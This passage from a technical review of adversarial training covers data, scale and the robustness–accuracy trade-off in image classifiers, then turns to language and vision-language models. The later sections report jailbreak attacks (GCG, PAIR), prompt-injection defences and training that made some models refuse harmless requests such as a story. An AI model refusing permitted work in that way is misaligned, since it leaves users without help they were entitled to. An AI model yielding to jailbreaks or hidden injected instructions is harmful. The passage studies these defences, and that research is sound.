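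A shortage of data can also explain part of the lost clean accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, by Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, shows that adding correctly labelled examples can reduce a model's clean accuracy, even when the model class contains a perfectly accurate and robust model.

Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₃, without noise, and a linear model has to learn the three weights. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), for which y = 1. Many weight vectors fit it, and training chooses the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm, (0, 0, 1). If we add the example (1, 1, 0), which also has y = 1, the smallest weight vector that fits both examples is (0.5, 0.5, 1).

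Let the features be independent with mean zero, and let x₁ have a variance of 1 and x₂ a variance of 10. The average squared error on new data is then

- 1 × 1² = 1 with one example
- 1 × 0.5² + 10 × 0.5² = 2.75 with two.

The extra example is correct, but it leads training to put weight on x₂, where mistakes add more to the error. If both variances were 1, the same example would have halved the error. A third example, such as (1, 0, 0), would determine all the weights and remove the error. In adversarial training, the attacked copies of the training images act as the extra examples.

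If this explanation is right, the loss in clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10. In the theorems of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the loss remains even with unlimited data.

Their remedy is robust self-training, which uses unlabelled inputs:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled inputs.
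3. Train a new model adversarially on both sets.

In the linear example, x₂ varies more than x₁ across the unlabelled inputs. Among the weights that fit both labelled examples, self-training selects those whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. These weights are about (0.91, 0.09, 1), and they reduce the error to 0.09. The true weights also fit both examples, so this selection can't move the model further from the truth.

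Raghunathan and colleagues prove a general version for noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data. The self-trained model's clean error is never higher than the ordinary model's, and its robust error equals its clean error. The theorem assumes that perturbations never change the correct answer, which is less likely to hold for images at large budgets. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) had earlier found that self-training also removed most of the trade-off when the task was to fit a staircase-shaped curve.

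### Unlabelled photographs

Unlabelled images help because robustness mostly requires stable predictions around each input, and an ordinary classifier can already label them fairly well. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved this for the normally distributed classes that Schmidt and colleagues had used to show the need for more data. In that setting, self-training needs no more labels than ordinary learning does. The other examples can be unlabelled, and the number needed grows at the same rate as when all the data is labelled, although the constant in the guarantee is 72 times larger.

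Some of the guessed labels are wrong, but this does limited damage. If 84% are right, the wrong 16% cancel out an equal number of correct ones, leaving about 68% of the true pattern in the average. The direction of the average hardly changes, and more examples reduce the noise.

Carmon and colleagues selected 500,000 extra training images for CIFAR-10 from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 was taken from. Raghunathan and colleagues used the same images to compare several training methods on a WideResNet-28-10. Robust accuracy is measured against 20-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

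| Training method | Clean | Robust | Clean, with extra images | Robust, with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The fairest comparison is between robust and ordinary models trained on the same images. PGD training trailed ordinary training by 7.9 points of clean accuracy without the extra images and by 4.6 with them. For TRADES, the gap fell from 11.2 points to 6.7. In both cases, the half a million extra images recovered about 40% of the lost clean accuracy. The PGD figures without extra images match those of Mądry and colleagues' original model, so differences in training may explain part of the change. But Gowal and colleagues' more controlled runs also gained about 6 points of clean accuracy and 8 of robust accuracy.

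The first row also shows that extra data does nothing for worst-case robustness without adversarial training.

Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from 531,000 extra SVHN images to test how much the labels matter. The extra images still raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and restoring the true labels added at most 1 more point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10. With only 4,000 labelled images, robust accuracy was 32.5% under a 20-step attack. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised it to 54.1%, compared with 55.5% when those images were labelled.

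Irrelevant images are a bigger problem than wrong labels. In Carmon and colleagues' theory, if only half the unlabelled data is relevant, the guarantee requires four times as much data in total. Uesato and colleagues saw the harm in practice when they made their own selections from Tiny Images:

| Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 84.92% | 52.58% |
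| 100,000 | 86.04% | 52.64% |
| 200,000 | 85.85% | 53.35% |
| 500,000 | 78.34% | 48.99% |

They attribute the drop at 500,000 to images that don't resemble CIFAR-10. Carmon and colleagues used just as many images with good results, so which images a developer chooses seems to matter at least as much as how many.

### Generated images

The owners of Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive images. In 2021, researchers showed that images from a generator trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images could serve as a substitute.

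Generated images help even though the generator has seen no new photographs, because it can produce plausible images between and around the real ones. This gives adversarial training many more places to enforce stable predictions. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which a large enough network trained this way would match one trained on the true distribution. The classifier that labels the generated images must be accurate on realistic images, and the generator must be able to produce any realistic image while being very unlikely to produce adversarial examples for that classifier.

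Generated training images can improve robustness even when they are unrealistic, though realistic ones help more. Gowal and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the pixels of each class and drew a million extremely blurry images from it. Training on a mixture of 80% real and 20% blurry images raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports a gain of 6.29 points with images from a diffusion model. It also reports that training on a million generated images alone worked better than training on the 50,000 real ones alone.

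*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence on data quantity. The researchers trained the same WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255 with different numbers of images from a newer diffusion model. Every run had the same number of updates, so the extra images didn't lengthen training.

| Generated images | Clean accuracy at the end | Best AutoAttack accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy at the end |
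|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.59% | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 87.47% | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 89.48% | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 90.58% | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 90.89% | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 91.15% | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting had disappeared by 500,000 images, ten times the size of the original training set. This is strong evidence that a lack of data causes it at this budget. Beyond that point, even a hundredfold increase added less than 2 points of robust accuracy, probably because the network was too small to benefit. Generated images also made longer training useful. With 20 million of them, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised final robust accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%. Without them, doubling the training length slightly lowered it.

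The quality of the generated images also matters. Training with a million crude images, made in five generation steps, gave 57.78% robust accuracy, while a million made in 20 steps gave 63.35%. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, adding images from a generator trained on the same dataset raised clean accuracy from 51.56% to 53.62%. Using a generator trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 65.19%, so some of the benefit of generated images can come from the extra real photographs used to train the generator.

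### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose steadily as researchers trained larger networks on more images. All the results below use a perturbation budget of 8/255 and AutoAttack or a similarly strong set of attacks.

| Work | Extra images | Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 500,000 photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
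| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | None | WideResNet-70-16 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million generated | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million generated | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million generated | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 50 million generated | ViT-L/2 | 95.8% | 75.0% |

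The entries up to 2024 are now mostly of historical interest. The 2025 vision transformer beat the 2024 model on both measures with a sixth as many generated images, so much of the recent progress comes from better networks. In 2026, Huang and colleagues' extra loss term, described earlier, improved results further.

To learn how far this approach could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million images from several generators. They fitted the formula

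loss = A/Pᵃ + B/nᵇ + E,

where P is the number of parameters, n is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. B and E also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images.

Under the formula, the number of parameters P and the number of training images n should increase at about the same rate when the generated images are good. By that standard, Wang and colleagues' best network was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train a smaller network, with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, on more images. Its robust accuracy was about 1 point higher.

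Under the formula, robust accuracy levels off at about 90%, even with perfect generated images. Getting close to that limit would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, several hundred million times as many as their best model used, so scaling up the same approach is not a realistic way to close the gap.

Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate of human accuracy on attacked images, described earlier, is also about 90%. Excluding the invalid images would raise it to 96.46%, so most of the errors come from attacks that make the image invalid.

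I wouldn't rely heavily on the agreement between the two figures. One is an extrapolation far beyond any network yet trained, and the other depends on labels from three members of the research team. The formula also covers only WideResNets, and other architectures could follow a different curve.

### Why the network has to grow too

Larger networks help because a robust model has to fit many examples without changing its output sharply near any of them. Bubeck and Sellke formalised this in 2021 by proving the law of robustness. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) summarises the law using the Lipschitz constant, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose there are n training examples, each with d input dimensions. For certain well-behaved distributions with noisy labels, a model then needs at least on the order of n × d parameters to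 fit the training data more closely than the noise should allow while keeping its Lipschitz constant small.

For the original CIFAR-10 training set, n × d is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. A WideResNet-28-10 has 36 million parameters and a WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million, so the law gives a plausible reason to prefer the larger one. With 50 million generated images, n × d is 154 billion, far more than the WideResNet-70-16's parameter count, yet that model became much more robust. This doesn't contradict the law, which applies only to models that fit their training data very closely, because Wang and colleagues found that training accuracy fell as they added generated images.

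Their experiments also support using larger networks with more data. With 50 million generated images, the smaller WideResNet reached 67.17% robust accuracy and the larger one 70.69%. Uesato and colleagues found that their networks couldn't fully fit the enlarged training set, and that increasing the depth from 34 to 106 layers raised robust accuracy from 53.35% to 56.30%.

A smooth fit to the training data doesn't guarantee robustness on new data. Bubeck and Sellke left the connection between the two as an open problem, and More and colleagues prove part of it for squared error. If σ² is the variance of the label noise, T is the clean training error and L is the Lipschitz constant, the robust generalisation gap is at least

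σ² − (√T + Lε)².

For example, if σ² = 0.25, T = 0.01 and Lε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.21. The model has memorised noise in the training labels, which can't help on new examples, however smooth the model is. But setting ε = 0 gives a similar gap of 0.24 for ordinary learning, so the formula doesn't explain why robust models overfit more.

More and colleagues also show that, for arbitrary distributions, a model that overfits needs a Lipschitz constant of at least order n^(1/d), the same rate others had found without an attacker. This bound is almost uninformative for CIFAR-10-sized images, because n^(1/d) is about 1.004 with 50,000 images and 1.006 with 50 million. When they consider only models with small error, the bound also depends on the perturbation budget.

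A broader survey also links robustness to network size, but it measures a different kind of robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much data was associated with a 3.2-point lower attack success rate, and ten times as many parameters with a 13.4-point lower one. Models with more data also tended to be larger (correlation 0.59), so the two figures partly measure the same thing.

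The attacks included geometric masks, image corruptions and changes of artistic style. They had no limit on size, and the attacker couldn't see inside the model. A model can resist these and still fail almost completely against PGD at 8/255, as the ordinary models with 500,000 extra images did. I would therefore not use these results to predict how much data adversarial training needs. But they agree with the CIFAR-10 work that data quality can matter more than quantity. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully selected dataset less than a hundredth the size of those used for some of its closest rivals.

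### Larger budgets

The studies that report gains from extra data on CIFAR-10 use the usual perturbation budgets, 8/255 for ℓ∞ attacks and about 0.5 for ℓ2 attacks. No published study seems to compare the same network trained at 16/255 with and without millions of generated images.

More data would probably help at 16/255 too, since networks trained at that budget also have to generalise from only 50,000 images. But in Schmidt and colleagues' model, doubling the budget roughly quadruples the number of examples needed. If robust overfitting followed the same rule, training at 16/255 would need about 2 million generated images, compared with the 500,000 that were enough at 8/255. Generating that many is easy, but the network might also have to be larger.

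Recovering clean accuracy looks harder. In Raghunathan and colleagues' experiments, self-training at small budgets gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary training on the labelled images alone, but at 8/255 it was still 3.4 points behind. Extra data can correct a poor estimate of which features are useful, but it can't make a feature useful if the attacker can reverse it. At 16/255 the attacker can reverse more features, and some attacked images no longer show their original class. Min and colleagues' examples, described earlier, suggest that more data could lower clean accuracy in that case.

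Wang and colleagues compared different numbers of generated images using a mid-sized network. Repeating that comparison at perturbation budgets of 12/255 and 16/255 would be a fairly small experiment, and it would show whether clean accuracy still rises with more data or levels off much earlier.

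## Do the same costs appear in language and vision-language models?

Adversarial training can also reduce ordinary ability in language and vision-language models, but the loss varies a lot. Some models lose almost nothing on knowledge tests but start refusing harmless requests. Developers also have to search for a workable budget, as they do with image models. That a larger budget requires more training data is still only an inference from work on images.

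### What a budget means for text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. An attacker can't change a token by a small amount, so researchers limit other things:

- the change to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model
- the change to activations, the numbers that the model computes in later layers
- the number of characters or tokens that the attacker changes or adds
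- the number of attempts that the attacker makes.

The first kind is the closest to an image budget. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) let the attacker add a vector δᵢ to the embedding of each token i, with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε. They express ε as a fraction of the average ℓ2 norm of the model's embeddings, so ε = 0.05 lets each embedding change by up to 5% of that average. Because the limit applies to each token separately, the total change can grow with the length of the prompt, and for 100 tokens its ℓ2 norm can reach 10ε.

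Researchers chose 8/255 for CIFAR-10 because people usually still see the same class after a change of that size. People can't check an embedding budget this way, since the altered embeddings usually don't correspond to any readable text. Edits to real text are readable, but a small edit can change the meaning completely. Changing one character can turn "now" into "not", and a few added words can form a new instruction.

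A perturbation budget counted in characters is easy to interpret. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports that a robust text encoder raised accuracy on news headlines from 44.5% to 63.3% when the attacker could change one character.

Training on altered embeddings is useful only if the model also becomes robust to attacks in real text. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under a text attack, though the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that they used only four models. Fu and Wang (2026) provide some theoretical support in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They prove for linear transformers that an upper bound on the error under input attacks falls as the embedding budget used in training grows.

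### Searching for the budget

A value of ε that works for one language model may not work for another. Xhonneux and colleagues used 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B and 0.075 for Zephyr-7B. For two smaller models, the paper's main text and its tables of settings give different values. The researchers expect a better search over settings alone to improve their results considerably.

When the budget applies to activations, researchers must also choose which layers to attack. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, tried several arrangements before choosing four evenly spaced layers. Each layer has its own ℓ2 limit, and they searched for a suitable limit in every experiment. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) attacks only the fourth layer, following the best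 configuration in an earlier paper.

The cleanest test of the budget is in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026). Elimadi continued training GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) at three embedding perturbation budgets, using the same billion tokens in the same order for every run. Elimadi also varied the weight on the attacked text in the training loss.

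Two tasks measured ordinary ability. In one, the model has to choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. In the other, it has to predict an end year later than the start year, and its score is the probability it gives to later years minus the probability it gives to other years.

| Embedding budget | Weight on attacked text | Rise in loss under attack | Name task, accuracy | Year task, score |
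|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.642 | 99.6% | 0.671 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.655 | 99.4% | 0.609 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.494 | 99.5% | 0.559 |
| 0.075 | 0.2 | 0.556 | 99.4% | 0.584 |
| 0.075 | 0.5 | 0.413 | 99.4% | 0.500 |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.495 | 99.5% | 0.554 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.362 | 99.4% | 0.442 |

With a weight of 0.5, doubling the perturbation budget from 0.05 to 0.10 lowered the year score by about a fifth and barely affected the name task. A developer who tested only the name task would have concluded that robustness did not reduce performance.

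Raising the weight can also have much the same effect as raising the budget. A budget of 0.10 with a weight of 0.2 gave almost the same results as a budget of 0.05 with a weight of 0.5. The same is true of ε and the TRADES weight in image classifiers.

Xhonneux and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model, when they varied ε and a setting of the training loss. At one extreme, the model was very robust but scored zero on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In the main text, they attribute greater robustness and lower ability to larger ε, but in an appendix they say the reverse. The main text is more plausible, because the same training without any attack barely improved Gemma's robustness.

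### Image encoders used with language models

Vision-language models such as LLaVA pass each image through an encoder and give the result to a language model. The encoder usually comes from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Developers can make the encoder robust without retraining the language model. The budget again limits changes to the pixels.

Two methods serve as the usual baselines. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) explains that TeCoA trains the encoder to classify attacked images correctly, using text descriptions of the classes. FARE uses no labels and instead trains the encoder to keep its output for an attacked image close to the original encoder's output for the clean image. This should disrupt the language model less than TeCoA does, because the language model was trained on the original encoder's outputs.

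Recent comparisons mostly support this. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), which trained CLIP with a perturbation budget of 1/255, FARE had the highest clean accuracy of the fine-tuning methods tested. The paper's method, which trains on attacked web images and their captions, averaged 55.84% clean and 38.39% robust accuracy. Adding terms to regularise how the model treats attacked images improved both figures.

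*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) tested encoders inside LLaVA with attacks of 8/255. FARE scored about 6 points higher than TeCoA on CIDEr, which compares captions with human ones, but about 1 point lower on questions about images. The paper's method, DAFT, beat FARE by 1.8 points on captions and 1.4 on questions.

Vision-language models also lose clean performance when they are made robust. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), replacing LLaVA's ordinary encoder with a robust one lowered the captioning score on clean images from 100.34 to 87.56, but raised the score under attacks of 4/255 from 9.58 to 55.00.

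Developers commonly train TeCoA and FARE encoders at 2/255 or 4/255, but none of these figures isolates the effect of that choice on clean scores. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that, under the same attack, LLaVA averaged 20.1 on four tasks with a FARE encoder trained at 2/255, while a version called Delta2, trained at 8/255, averaged 61.5. Delta2 also had adversarial pretraining on web-scale data and adversarial training of the whole system to follow instructions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the budget either. Results from image classifiers suggest that training at 4/255 lowers clean performance more than training at 2/255, but they don't establish how large the difference is for these encoders.

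### General ability and refusals

Most adversarial training of language models aims to stop them from helping with harmful requests. Xhonneux and colleagues proposed two methods that attack embeddings during training. CAT teaches the model to refuse harmful requests under attack, and also trains it on ordinary conversations to keep it useful. CAPO penalises the model for moving too far from its original answers, instead of training it on ordinary conversations.

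The table shows results for three models. GCG is an automated search for text to add to a request, and PAIR uses another language model to reword the request.

| Model | Training | MMLU | Harmless requests answered | GCG success | PAIR success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Original | 69.4% | 97.5% | 25% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 67.3% | 65% | 5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 67.2% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
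| Gemma 2B | Original | 38.9% | 100% | 70% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 38.3% | 100% | 5% | 15% |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 37.5% | 100% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 54.3% | 100% | 87.5% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 50.7% | 100% | 17.5% | 77.5% |

MMLU scores fell by at most 3.6 points, far less than image classifiers usually lose. But Phi-3-Mini trained with CAT refused about a third of harmless requests, such as one for a story. Each test had only 40 requests, so one answer changes a result by 2.5 points.

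Standard knowledge tests can miss unnecessary refusals because they usually omit the chat format that people use with these models. A Zephyr model trained with R2D2, an earlier method that trains on text attacks, scored 61.7% on MMLU but answered only 42.5% of harmless requests. When Xhonneux and colleagues gave it 5,700 MMLU questions in the chat format, it refused 308.

A model's refusals can change a lot even when the perturbation budget stays the same. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) gave more weight to the attacked examples with the highest loss, without changing the budget. For Llama-3-8B trained with CAT, one version of this reweighting lowered average attack success from 6.25% to zero, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 100% to 65%. MMLU fell by less than 1 point. With another version,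 the model still answered every harmless request, but attack success fell only to 4.5%.

However, refusals don't always increase. Applying the first version to MixAT, which trains on both embedding and text attacks, reduced attack success from about 3% to about 1% and raised the share of harmless requests answered from 90% to 100%.

Training against attacks on activations can also work well. Sheshadri and colleagues compared ordinary refusal training of Llama-3-8B with refusal training that also attacked the model's embeddings and activations. Attack success below is an average over six kinds of attack.

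| Training | MMLU | Harmless requests answered | Attack success | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.8% | 100% | 19.6% | – |
| Refusal training | 63.9% | 100% | 6.0% | 1 |
| With embedding and activation attacks | 61.3% | 99.8% | 1.8% | 9 |

Training against the attacks lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.6 points and caused almost no extra refusals of harmless requests, even though these resembled the harmful ones in style. Training also penalised changes to the model's answers in everyday conversations, to preserve its ordinary behaviour. Compute increased ninefold, close to the elevenfold increase for ten-step PGD on images. R2D2 took more than 6,500 times as much compute as refusal training on Llama-2, because searching for attacks in text is much slower.

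### Stronger training attacks

The effort put into the training attack is also a kind of budget. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) varied it in a defence against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page take control of a model that reads it. In one experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, the training attack used either five or ten steps to adjust a few extra embeddings placed in the hidden instruction, while the rest of the training stayed the same.

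| Position of the extra embeddings | MMLU-Pro, 5 steps | MMLU-Pro, 10 steps | Attack success, 5 steps | Attack success, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random places | 45.3% | 40.4% | 7.0% | 4.4% |
| Between sentences | 45.2% | 25.9% | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| At the end | 46.7% | 38.9% | 4.4% | 2.2% |

Doubling the number of steps in the training attack lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by 5 to 19 points, but lowered attack success by only 1 to 3 points. This is strong evidence that a more powerful training attack can damage a language model's general ability. The small drop in attack success also did not justify the lower scores, because training on fixed text attacks gave 46.7% on MMLU-Pro and 1.8% attack success.

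Searching for strong attacks in real text, by contrast, did not measurably lower MMLU-Pro accuracy. Chen and colleagues tried up to 240 versions of each hidden instruction and trained the model on the most effective one. With the same loss as before, the model scored 46.2%, within the margin of error of the 46.7% from training on fixed attacks. One possible reason is that real text limits how an attacker can change the model's internal signals, so the model doesn't have to ignore signals it needs for ordinary text.

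They then changed the loss so that training compares the model's behaviour on an attacked prompt with the original model's behaviour on the clean prompt. FARE does something similar for images. With both changes, the model averaged 47.5% on six tests of ordinary ability, compared with 46.9% for the original model. An attacker with 800 attempts succeeded 12.3% of the time, compared with 89.1% against the earlier defence trained on fixed attacks.

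This took 18 hours on 16 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours. Training the larger Qwen3.6-27B took only 56 GPU-hours because it reused the saved attacks. After training, it averaged 89.1% on the same six tests, up from 88.9%, and attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time.

### How the compute needed grows with model size

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) measures how much training compute is needed to reach a fixed level of robustness. The data came from experiments by Howe and colleagues on Pythia language models of 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, trained as text classifiers. The main task was to recognise spam.

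Canale added up the compute for training and for finding attacks until attack success fell to 10% or less and stayed there at the next test. Accuracy on ordinary messages also had to stay within 2 points of its starting value. All 16 runs met these conditions. If N is the number of parameters, the compute needed grew in proportion to

N^0.60, with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78.

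A model ten times larger therefore needed about four times as much compute for the defence. Its original training took ten times as much, so the defence's compute fell from about 0.3% of the original training compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Three other classification tasks gave exponents between 0.35 and 0.49.

The true exponent could be higher, because the training recipe also changed with model size. The smallest model went through 60 rounds of adversarial training and the largest only 5, which may have overstated how much training the small models needed. Among the four smallest models, which shared a recipe, the estimated exponent was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. No model of any size reached the target when trained against a weaker attack.

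These results are encouraging for simple classifiers, where accuracy is easy to preserve. A chatbot has many more abilities to preserve, and Canale draws no conclusion about current leading models. The measurements also use a fixed target, so they don't show how much more compute a larger perturbation budget would require.

They do include a count of the training examples needed for robustness, which fell with model size N in proportion to N^(−0.42). A model ten times larger therefore needed about 60% fewer examples. But the count only compares robust models of different sizes, so it doesn't show whether robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning, or whether a larger budget needs more than a smaller one. The idea that a larger budget requires more data for language models still rests on the theory and on experiments with images.
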